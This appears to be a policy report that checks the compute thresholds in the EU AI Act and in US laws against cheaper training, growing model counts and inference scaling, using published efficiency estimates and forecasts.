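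The 10^25 threshold is meant to identify models with high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission's guidelines confirm that this is not a fixed level. It rises as the best models improve, but the threshold stays the same until someone changes it.

A developer whose model is above the threshold can still argue that the model is not among the most advanced, for example by submitting test results, but it has to prove this and must carry out its duties in the meantime. It can't make this case by pointing to good safeguards, because the guidelines treat those as ways of managing a systemic risk, not as evidence that there is none. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

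### The European and American rules compared

The American rules all use 10^26, but they attach different conditions and duties to it.

| Rule | What it applies to | Main duties | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP in total | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect against cyberattack | Applies since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
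| US Executive Order 14110 | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Tell the government about training plans, security measures and the results of safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million | Write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, undergo outside audits | Vetoed in September 2024 |
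| California SB 53 | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties for developers whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a report on each new model and disclose serious safety incidents to the state; larger developers also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 |

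Llama 3.1 405B is over the European threshold and well under every American one. DeepSeek-V3 is under all of them.

In the EU, the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The July 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk duties but did not change the training-compute threshold. The consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* still has the figure from December 2023.

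President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, was the first of these rules to take effect. It set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. It also had a separate threshold for large groups of chips, based on their speed rather than the total number of operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives the main figure as 10^20 operations a second. Chips running constantly at that speed would complete 10^26 operations in less than twelve days, so the government could have learned that the capacity for a very large training run existed even if no developer had announced one. President Trump revoked the order for political reasons on taking office, before it had been in force long enough to show whether its threshold would become outdated.

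California's SB 1047 would have covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The cost condition would have limited the number of models covered as computation became cheaper, but it would also have excluded equally capable models that cost less to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he questioned whether a threshold should depend on cost and computation at all, or whether the state should look at a system's actual risks.

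A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the 10^26 threshold despite his doubts about computation as a measure. Its duties were lighter than SB 1047's, and most of the more demanding ones applied only to companies with high revenue. The revenue test exempts small companies from those duties even if they train very large models, but it does not measure what a model can do. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a cost condition like SB 1047's, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it after agreeing to changes that brought it close to SB 53.

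### What counts as "cumulative" compute

The Spanish presidency's compromise referred to the compute used for a model's training. The final AI Act refers to the "cumulative" amount, which under an accompanying recital includes compute used for work meant to improve the model before deployment, such as pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. Pre-training is the long first run on a large body of data. Fine-tuning is further training on selected examples to improve the model at particular tasks.

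Heim and Koessler proposed counting only pre-training compute. They argued that the scaling laws that justify a threshold were measured on pre-training, and that fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of. Many companies also fine-tune the same model many times, which would require repeated recounts. Yet they acknowledged that work after pre-training, which their count would exclude, could improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

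*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service that Heim also co-wrote, took a broader view. It recommended counting all computation that directly adjusts the finished model's parameters, with specific exceptions. By then, several companies had released "reasoning" models, which rely more on training after the first run. The study said its recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier. It also noted that, of the companies making such models, only DeepSeek had published details of its training methods or how it divided up the computation.

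The Commission's guidelines, published in July 2025, do not bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Under their general rule, developers count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, but not safety tests, failed experiments whose results are discarded, or research that helps only by teaching the staff. A low-precision operation counts the same as a high-precision one, although it is less work for a chip.

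Synthetic data, which is training material produced by an AI model, is harder to account for. If the data is private, the developer must count the computation used to generate it, including the computation spent on material it discarded. A developer that generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten must count the computation for all 100. If the data is public, the developer counts none of it, because synthetic text on the internet may be impossible to distinguish from other text. The same dataset can therefore add to one model's total but not another's, though it improves both equally.

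Distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of a stronger one, creates a bigger gap. Suppose a company trains a large model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A second company spends 10^24 FLOP running that model to produce private training data, and another 3 × 10^24 training a small model on the data. Under the guidelines, the computation used to train the large model does not count toward the small model's total, even though much of the small model's ability may come from the large one. The small model's total is therefore 4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the threshold.

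Counting the parent model's training compute would cause the opposite problem, since even a tiny model distilled from a large one would then exceed the threshold. The first version of New York's RAISE Act took a middle approach, covering a model distilled from a frontier model if training the new one cost more than $5 million.

Reinforcement learning raises a similar question. Here, a model attempts many tasks and a program adjusts it according to how well it did, often using a second model to score the attempts. The guidelines exclude the computation used to train the scoring model, but their list of exclusions does not mention the computation used to run it. *Thomson* (2026), a developer's report on its own models, counts 32 chips set aside for scoring throughout each reinforcement-learning stage as a separate block of hardware in the total. That fits the Commission's general rule, though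 a developer who read only the list of exclusions might reach a different answer. The developer also had to use utilisation figures measured on its smaller model to estimate the larger model's total.

Companies often modify models that others have made, and a rule has to define when the modifier becomes responsible. When the original developer keeps training its own model, the guidelines treat the result as the same model and add the new computation to its total, even after release. Another company that modifies the model normally becomes the provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The European Commission chose a proportion because training on a given amount of new data takes more computation in a larger model. SB 1047 would instead have used a fixed figure, treating a covered model as new after 3 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning.

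The one-third rule has an odd result for very large models. A third of Llama 3.1 405B's training compute is almost 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company could use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to modify that model without becoming its provider under this test, although a new model trained with the same amount would be presumed to pose a systemic risk. With DeepSeek-V3, the modifier becomes the provider after using about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. It also has to count the original training, so the modified model would cross the EU threshold once the modifications totaled about 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP. When it wrote the guidelines, the Commission expected few modifications to reach a third, and it described the test as mainly forward-looking.

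### What a fixed threshold assumes

A drafter who writes a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP into a law assumes that a given amount of training compute will keep producing about the same level of ability. But the scaling laws only describe what happens when a developer uses more computation with much the same methods, and methods improve. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* warned within weeks of the deal on the Act that a FLOP threshold would become less useful as smaller models trained on more and better data caught up with larger ones. In 2025 a comment published by the law firm Pinsent Masons cited DeepSeek as proof that developers could reach frontier capabilities with less computation.

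The drafter also assumes that few models will exceed the threshold. Erben and colleagues advised using it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, by April 2026, tens of models were on course to pass 10^25 within months. Raising the threshold would reduce that number, but Heim and Koessler pointed out that better training methods are a reason to lower it.

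Finally, using a training-compute threshold assumes that a model's ability is largely fixed once training ends. The AI Act's recital counts only computation done before deployment. The Commission's guidelines add later training, but not the computation a model uses to answer users. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compared the AI Act with Executive Order 14110, found that neither attached any duty to that computation. Letting a model work for hours instead of seconds may improve its answers without changing its training compute.

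## Checking a threshold against cheaper training and more models

Before a vote on a compute threshold, its drafters can use simple arithmetic to check two of its assumptions: that a given amount of training compute will keep producing the same ability, and that few models will exceed the threshold. They need estimates of how quickly the compute needed for a given ability is falling, how quickly the largest training runs are growing, and how many developers are following behind the leaders. Researchers have published all three, but the first is by far the least certain.

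### How researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how little computation a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. If a model needed 10^25 FLOP one year and a developer can match its test scores the next year with 2 × 10^24, efficiency has improved fivefold. Researchers usually give the improvement as a yearly factor. If the factor is g, then after t years:

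compute needed for the same ability = original compute ÷ g^t

Gains in algorithmic efficiency come from better model designs, training procedures and data, and nobody can observe them directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the usual way of estimating them to the way economists estimate productivity. Economists attribute to productivity whatever growth in output extra labour and capital do not explain. AI researchers likewise attribute to algorithmic efficiency whatever improvement extra computation does not explain, so any mistake in measuring ability or computation ends up in the estimate.

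Researchers can choose a test score, find the models that each set a new low for the computation needed to reach it, and draw a line through them. They can also fit a statistical model to data on hundreds of AI models, or train small models with and without a particular innovation to see how much computation it saves.

In an early estimate from 2020, Hernandez and Brown found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an influential image-recognition model from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. For language models, the standard estimate comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of 231 models released between 2012 and 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they found that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. That is a 2.7-fold fall each year, which later writers usually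 round to three. The 95% confidence interval ran from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or a yearly factor of 1.8 to 6.3.

Several newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual pairs of models and found a median of about tenfold a year, with a range from twofold to 400-fold, but called this method "quite unreliable". Its main statistical method gave sixfold. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to restrain AI development, studied models from 2023 to 2025. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives Scher's results as 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how they are averaged. Scher forecast 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold.

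In February 2026 Ho, who had led the 2024 study, reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Ho's best guess, including post-training, had risen to about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. Ho also reported that when researchers recalculated the 2024 estimate with updated data, its interval widened to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold. In August, Barnett cited a range of threefold to 60-fold a year in *The Closing Window* (2026). This range covers the researchers' central estimates, so the full uncertainty is wider.

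Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives a low-end estimate of progress, about 1.6-fold a year, with data and model size held constant. This estimate leaves out some of the main ways training has become more efficient.

### Why the estimates differ so much

The disagreement is partly about what to measure. The 2024 study covered only pre-training. Scher measured "catch-up", meaning how quickly anyone can reach an existing level of ability with less computation. Followers know that the goal is achievable, may have read how the leader did it, and can train on the leading model's outputs, so progress by the leaders themselves could be slower.

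A regulator that wants to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability needs the catch-up rate, because a model with that ability is equally dangerous whether its developer invented a better method or borrowed from someone else's model.

The savings also depend on how much computation a developer uses. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with up to 29 million parameters and changed one feature at a time. Most changes saved less than half the computation. But switching from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which most current language models use, saved more at higher levels of performance. Transformers needed about an eighth of the computation to reach a modest level of performance and one twenty-ninth to reach a higher one.

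Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated these results to about 10^23 FLOP, which they took as typical of notable models in 2023, though the largest runs that year used far more. At that level, the transformer and a better balance between model size and data accounted for 88% of the gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. A developer with little compute would have seen much slower progress. That would help a compute threshold, because the developers with the largest training runs would save the most compute. However, as Epoch AI points out, the largest of these experiments used about 10^18 FLOP, and the conclusions concern models trained with 100,000 times as much. The experiments also did not test better data, which Ho thinks explains much of the recent progress.

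Records of training compute are also poor. Many developers do not publish the figures, so researchers have to estimate them. Epoch AI considers its "confident" estimates accurate to within a factor of three and its "speculative" ones to within a factor of 30. Errors this large matter a great deal when researchers compare models released only weeks apart. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Repeating that gain every month would imply an absurd 240 million-fold improvement in efficiency over a year.

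Scher's results had a milder version of this problem, with yearly rates ranging from about twofold at one level of ability to 30,000-fold at another. In the comments on the full post, a reader argued that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had produced the high figures. When Scher removed both, the average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The reader withdrew the objection but still thought the method unreliable, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to do well on standard tests. The reader also considered threefold too low for catch-up, so the two disagreed more about the method than the rate.

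Threefold a year is therefore a cautious assumption for someone checking a threshold, and tenfold is a reasonable alternative. The evidence doesn't justify a more precise estimate.

### Where 10^25 would be now

The EU's negotiators settled on 10^25 FLOP in December 2023. Suppose they had wanted the threshold to represent the same level of ability permanently, and the computation needed for that ability fell threefold a year. Three years later, the threshold would need to be:

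10^25 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP

Now suppose they had wanted it to stay at the same distance from the largest training runs. Epoch AI's long-run trend has those growing 4.6-fold a year, so the threshold would need to be:

10^25 × 4.6^3 ≈ 9.7 × 10^26 FLOP

That is roughly 10^27, about 2,600 times the first answer.

A fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP achieves neither aim. On these assumptions, a developer can now match the ability of a 10^25 model from 2023 with a twenty-seventh of the computation, and has none of the extra duties unless the Commission designates the model individually. The threshold has also fallen far behind the largest training runs. In December 2023 it was a fifth of the largest known run, Google's Gemini Ultra, which used 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If the trend has held, it is now about one five-hundredth of the largest run.

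The drafter has to choose whether the threshold should track a fixed level of ability or the frontier, because a number between the two answers would still miss cheaply trained models that reach the old level of ability and would cover many that are nowhere near the frontier. One reason to track a fixed level is that a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is no less dangerous when a hundred better models exist. But regulators know least about the newest abilities, which is a reason to follow the frontier. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so its wording favours a rising threshold.

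Erben and colleagues raised this choice in their study for the Commission's research service and treated it as a policy question that science could not settle. They also pointed out that society may adapt to a once-dangerous ability, for example by using other AI models to defend against it. Even a regulator concerned only with danger might then be able to raise the threshold.

A lower threshold would apply to old models as well as new ones. A model trained inefficiently in 2022 with 5 × 10^23 FLOP would be above a threshold of 3.7 × 10^23 despite being far less capable than GPT-4. Erben and colleagues suggested that a lower threshold might need a condition about when the developer trained the model. A threshold of 3.7 × 10^23 would also be less than four times the 10^23 FLOP that the Commission uses as a guide to whether a model is general-purpose, so many ordinary general-purpose models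 would move into the upper tier.

The lower figure depends heavily on the assumed rate of progress:

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Basis | Equivalent of 10^25 FLOP after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Gundlach, with data and model size held fixed | 2.4 × 10^24 |
| 3-fold | The 2024 estimate, rounded | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 1.0 × 10^22 |
| 60-fold | The higher of MIRI's two results | 4.6 × 10^19 |

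The last row isn't believable, because it implies that a single chip doing a million billion operations a second could train a model like GPT-4 in about 13 hours, which nobody can do. The rate was measured while several companies were catching up with one leader, so it probably won't hold for three years. But the figure falls in every row, so a drafter can be confident that it will keep falling, even without knowing how fast.

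The growth of the largest training runs is better documented, though not perfectly regular. If compute had grown 4.6-fold a year from Gemini Ultra, the largest run in February 2025 would have used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. xAI released Grok 3 that month, and Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

### Forecasts of how many models will cross

A fixed threshold also covers more models each year as more companies can afford the computation. In spring 2025, two groups published forecasts of how many models such thresholds would cover.

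Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) first estimates the size of the largest training run in each future year from investment, chip prices and the length of the run. It then assumes that other models will be distributed below the largest one as they have been since 2010, and counts how many exceed a threshold. Of its three scenarios, the median one continues existing trends. In the conservative one, companies finish the computing clusters already under construction and then stop spending more. The aggressive one assumes an investment boom involving many developers.

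| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of those, models with over 10% of the largest run's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | 10 | about 30 | 80 |
| Total models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

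The conservative column is the most useful for testing a rule. Even if investment levels off and only three models a year come close to the largest one, the number of models above 10^26 still grows sixfold in three years. So even a drafter who expects the AI boom to end has to plan for the rule to cover a growing number of models.

These counts cover "notable" models, meaning those that are widely used, highly cited, expensive to train or otherwise important. Epoch AI also counts a model and its later variants as one, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built on it, are a single entry. A law that treated each modified version as a new model would cover more models. The researchers checked whether the world could supply enough electricity for the training they predicted, and cut the assumed investment in the median and aggressive scenarios when that looked doubtful.

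In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) projected that the total computation available for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assumed that 40% of it would go towards training released models, falling to 30% from 2027, and divided that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. They expected a median of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% confidence interval of 103 to 306. For 10^26 FLOP, the median was 81 and the interval 45 to 148.

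Epoch AI's median scenario reaches 80 models above 10^26 by 2028, so the two forecasts differ by about a year at most. Both rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models and would share any errors in it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be.

Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold that covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. The median forecast was then steady at 14 to 16 new models a year, although the 90% interval ran from six to 35. A regulator could plan its staffing much more easily around these numbers than around a list that grows faster every year.

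Erben and colleagues forecast the number of models above 10^25 FLOP for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026. Across those dates, their confidence intervals ran from 25 models to 2,007. A small team could look at each of 25 models properly, but it would need a largely automatic process for 2,007. A range this wide within a single year gives a regulator little idea how many people to hire.

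Some models in these forecasts would not fall under the AI Act. Kumar and Manning note that some developers release models only outside the EU, and that it is unclear whether image and video generators count as general-purpose. But companies that modify existing models could add to the total.

### Counts so far

Epoch AI has also searched for models that have already crossed 10^25. It found 33, plus 22 that were probably below the threshold but could not be ruled out. The newest entries date from mid-2025, so the list can't be used to check the forecasts for 2027 and later, but it allows a rough check on the near-term forecast by Erben and colleagues. Even if all 22 doubtful models were above the threshold, the total would be 55, close to the bottom of the range they forecast.

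The 33 models come from 12 developers, more than the "handful" of companies the Commission described when it explained the threshold. The developers include Inflection, the Saudi oil company Aramco and Mistral, the French company that Clark had expected the rule to reach. Epoch AI estimates that Aramco's model and the first Mistral Large were each trained with about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the threshold. Some of the 33 models may not be available in Europe, but the list supports Clark's prediction that a threshold of 10^25 would affect companies well beyond the few leaders.

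Only two models on the list, Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10^26. A threshold that had risen with the largest training runs since December 2023 would have reached almost exactly that level by mid-2025. It would have covered far fewer than the 10 to 20 models that Erben and colleagues thought a regulator should examine.

Epoch AI rates nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. When a developer has published too little, the researchers often estimate its model's training compute from test scores. When they checked this method on models with known training compute, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, it gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. A regulator using this method would have wrongly placed the model above the EU's threshold.

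Later counts of notable models will also be hard to compare with the 2025 forecasts because Epoch AI has tightened its definition. A model now needs 5,000 citations to qualify on citations alone, up from 1,000. Epoch AI has also raised the cost criterion to at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model yet trained. If later counts fall below the forecasts, the stricter definition could be part of the reason.

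### Strong models below the threshold

DeepSeek's models show how capable a model trained with less than the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP can be. On an index Scher used, which averages ten widely used tests, Grok 3 scored between 45 and 50 in February 2025, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 that September. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained V3.2-Exp with 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the figure for Grok 3 and well under half the threshold.

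The comparison exaggerates the gain in training efficiency. Many considered Grok 3 an inefficient model for its size, and reasoning models like DeepSeek's do better partly because they use more computation when they answer. Still, a regulator that looked only at training compute would have imposed the extra duties on the weaker model's developer and not the stronger one's.

Some of the difference comes from what developers do after pre-training. In a 2025 article written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, Epoch AI describes R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek made by training DeepSeek-V3 further with reinforcement learning. This training raised the share of problems the model solved in a difficult American mathematics competition from 10% to 71%. It used about a fifth as much computation as pre-training, so the total rose only from about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to 4 × 10^24.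 A threshold that counts every operation equally cannot reflect how much the extra training improved the model.

Distillation has a similar effect. In an early example, researchers distilled Google's language model BERT into a smaller one, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's performance and took about 3% as much computation to train. Large companies now use the technique routinely. Meta, for instance, trained the small and medium versions of Llama 4 partly on the outputs of a much larger model, Behemoth.

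If distilling a capable model above the EU's threshold took the same share of the original's training compute as distilling BERT did, the copy would need only 3 × 10^23 FLOP for every 10^25 used to train the original. Current models are much larger than BERT and may not compress as well. But a regulator can't assume that an ability first seen in models above the threshold will stay limited to them.

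Distillation and reinforcement learning also limit how much updating the threshold can help. The article by Epoch AI and the Google DeepMind writers accepts that regular updates could handle steady improvements in pre-training. The harder problem is that developers keep changing which kinds of computation they rely on, and nobody knows well how much ability each kind adds or how the kinds interact.

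### Hooker's objection and the case for a rough filter

In a 2024 critique, Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between computation and risk was uncertain and changing quickly, and that smaller models were increasingly outperforming much larger ones. On this view, a regulator that sets any compute threshold, whether 10^25 or another figure, overestimates how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale.

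Much of the evidence since then supports Hooker's account of the technology. The wide range of efficiency estimates shows how poorly researchers can predict a model's ability from the computation used to train it, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp is a clear example of a better model from a smaller training run.

Defenders of thresholds reply that the number is only a first filter, so it has to pick out models that deserve a closer look, not measure risk. Erben and colleagues add that the EU's filter need not be perfect because the Commission can designate models below it. Under a law without that power, any model the threshold missed would escape the duties.

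Distillation gives this reply some support. Ho notes that it makes an existing level of ability cheaper to reach but does not by itself produce a higher one. Someone usually has to train a large model first. A regulator that examines the largest runs can therefore learn about many new abilities when they first appear, and has some time to prepare before cheaper models have them too, though perhaps only months at the catch-up rates Scher measured.

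The reply is weaker if the most capable model is not the one trained with the most compute. Erben and colleagues saw no sign of this, but warned that developers might stop enlarging their base models and improve them through further training instead, which would break the link between compute and ability. By September 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5, because it had concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to reverse this, so the change may have been temporary. A threshold well below the compute used in the largest training runs can still cover such a model, but one set just below that level might miss the most capable model of the year.

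Hooker's objection therefore doesn't rule out using a compute threshold to choose models for closer examination, provided the regulator can also act on models below it. The growing number of models above the threshold is a separate difficulty. Examining a harmless model may place little burden on its developer, but the regulator still has to read the results. If there are 165 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, as in Kumar and Manning's median projection, most of the regulator's work could be on models no longer close to the frontier.

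## Checking a threshold against computation spent when a model is used

On 12 September 2024, six weeks after the AI Act entered into force, OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) reproduces a chart from the announcement showing that o1's score on a difficult mathematics test rose both with more computation for extra training and with more computation for each answer. Of the two, a training-compute threshold counts only the extra training. Its drafters therefore need to estimate how capable a model below the threshold could become with more computation per answer, and check whether any other part of the rule would then apply to it.

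### How extra computation improves an answer

Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 37 billion active parameters, needs about 7.4 × 10^13 FLOP to write 1,000 tokens. The simplest form of inference scaling is to let the model write more before it gives its final answer. It can then split a problem into steps and correct earlier mistakes.

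A model can also make many separate attempts at the same problem. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, call this parallel scaling, as opposed to the sequential kind in which one line of reasoning gets longer. Suppose a model solves a certain problem once in every 100 tries. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of N attempts is correct is:

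1 − 0.99^N

That comes to 63% for 100 attempts and 99% for 500. But someone still has to find the correct answer among the wrong ones. Taking the most common answer would probably fail here because correct answers are so rare. If the problem is to write a computer program, though, running every attempt through a set of tests would quickly show which one works.

The two methods are easy to combine. A hundred attempts of 100,000 tokens each use 10 million tokens, 10,000 times as many as the 1,000-token answer. For the model above, that takes about 7.4 × 10^17 FLOP, and somewhat more in practice because each token requires more computation as the text gets longer. This is still only about one four-millionth of DeepSeek-V3's training compute. Someone with a single important question could afford it, though it would be too expensive for a company serving millions of users to answer every question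 this way.

Developers also build software around a model that lets it search the web, run code, read the results and try again. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, which makes Anthropic's Claude much better at programming by connecting it to tools and databases. OpenAI's o3 also did much better on tests with tools than without them. Such software usually increases the computation used for inference, because the model has to write more tokens to plan its steps and use the tools. But some of the benefit has little to do with computation, since a web search can supply a fact that the model would never have worked out by thinking longer.

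Game-playing programs showed years earlier how much computation during use could improve performance. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself. According to Ord, its trained network had an estimated rating of 3,055 when it chose moves without looking ahead, about the level of a professional player. When a search program ran the same network thousands of times per move, the rating was 5,185, far above any human's.

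### From o1 to the evidence of 2026

Epoch AI compared o1 at its highest reasoning setting with GPT-4o, the earlier OpenAI model on which it was probably based. The score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest problems in the MATH mathematics test. Epoch AI estimates that the additional training took less than 10% of the computation used to pre-train GPT-4o.

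OpenAI has not published the figures needed to confirm this. The comparison also combines two changes, because o1 was both trained to reason and given more time to do it. The combined effect is still informative for someone checking a threshold, because a developer with a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP could add 10% more training and have a much better model at 9.9 × 10^24, just below the EU's threshold.

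*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) cites an estimate that, on three science and mathematics tests, a model without reasoning would have needed about ten times as much training compute to match a reasoning model of similar scale. On those tests, the model trained with 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP might therefore perform like a non-reasoning model trained with nearly 10^26 FLOP.

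Gains from so little computation may not continue. In 2025, Epoch AI reported that the computation used for reasoning training had been growing about tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the training total. Reasoning training would then add more to the total measured against a threshold. Ord notes that xAI reportedly used as much computation for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as for pre-training, about 10^26 FLOP, without a significant improvement in performance.

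Ruiloba Portilla, who did the research during a MIRI fellowship, also compared models' test scores with the number of tokens the models used. For models released in each half-year period, scores rose with more tokens and then levelled off. Newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens, and on most tests their scores also kept improving up to a higher number of tokens.

The clearest figures are for GPQA Diamond, where models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to score 70%. Models trained with about a tenth as much computation could match that score, but needed 1.6 million tokens, about 14 times as many. So a regulator who saw only the score could not tell which side of the EU's threshold a model fell on.

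Companies are also getting much more agent work out of their chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, capacity for agentic inference, the computation agents use as they work, grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. These figures do not measure how well the agents perform, but drafters should expect long-running agents to become a normal way to use a model.

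### Converting inference into training compute

In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, uses 10,000 times more inference than usual and performs like a model trained with 10^27. Ord cites an estimate that ten times more inference can improve performance as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training. An increase of 10,000 times is four tenfold steps, so the equivalent training compute would be:

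low estimate: 10^24 × 3^4 ≈ 8 × 10^25 FLOP

high estimate: 10^24 × 10^4 = 10^28 FLOP

Ord's figure of 10^27 is between the two. To reach it, each tenfold increase in inference would have to be worth about 5.6 times more training. A drafter can make the same calculation for smaller increases:

| Inference multiplied by | Equivalent training compute, low estimate | Equivalent training compute, high estimate |
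|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 × 10^24 | 10^25 |
| 100 | 9 × 10^24 | 10^26 |
| 1,000 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 10^27 |
| 10,000 | 8.1 × 10^25 | 10^28 |

The calculation also works in reverse. To match a model at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, this model would need between 10 and about 125 times more inference. To match one at the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, it would need between 100 and about 15,500 times more. The EU estimate is more reliable because it extrapolates the exchange rate less far.

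The rate comes from work done before o1. In an earlier Forethought essay, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord credits two sources for it. One is *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), for which Jones trained AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, to play the board game Hex. Jones found a simple relationship between training and inference, in which more of one could make up for less of the other.

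Jones had not expected this, because play seemed to need so much less computation than training. Jones's explanation was that during a game, a program only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to prepare it for every position it might encounter. The same reasoning could apply to a language model answering one question, though Hex has very simple rules and a clear winner.

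The other source is a 2023 review by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson for Epoch AI. They examined five techniques, including repeated attempts and chains of thought, and found that developers could usually cut training computation tenfold by using 10 to 100 times more computation at inference. This gives the range of 3 to 10. If replacing a tenfold increase in training takes 100 times more inference, each tenfold increase in inference replaces only about a threefold increase in training.

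Ruiloba Portilla's results allow a rough check of Ord's figure with newer models. According to the article, cutting training compute tenfold requires 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute, or 25 times as much. The token counts for GPQA Diamond imply only 14 times as much. In Ord's example, the first multiplier gives about 7 × 10^26 FLOP and the second about 3 × 10^27, both close to Ord's 10^27.

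This agreement is weaker than it looks, because the data cover only one tenfold difference in training, while the example spans three. The comparison also counts tokens rather than operations. Models with less training are usually smaller and need less computation per token, so 14 times as many tokens would normally take less than 14 times as much computation.

### Plateaus, checking and cost

Computation spent when a model is used can replace only a limited amount of training. Villalobos and Atkinson expected that combining techniques could replace at most a 100- to 1,000-fold difference in training on most tasks, which puts Ord's example at the very edge of the range. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many* similarly limits the trade-off, often to a few orders of magnitude. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that the plateaus slightly undermine Ord's example, but still advises regulators to allow for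 a possible jump in ability.

Ord also expects plateaus but points out that developers keep moving them. OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times more computation than o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. There is also some doubt about what Ruiloba Portilla's curves show, because they combine results from different models. Scores could fall at very high token counts because weaker models tend to write more, not because extra time stopped helping any particular model.

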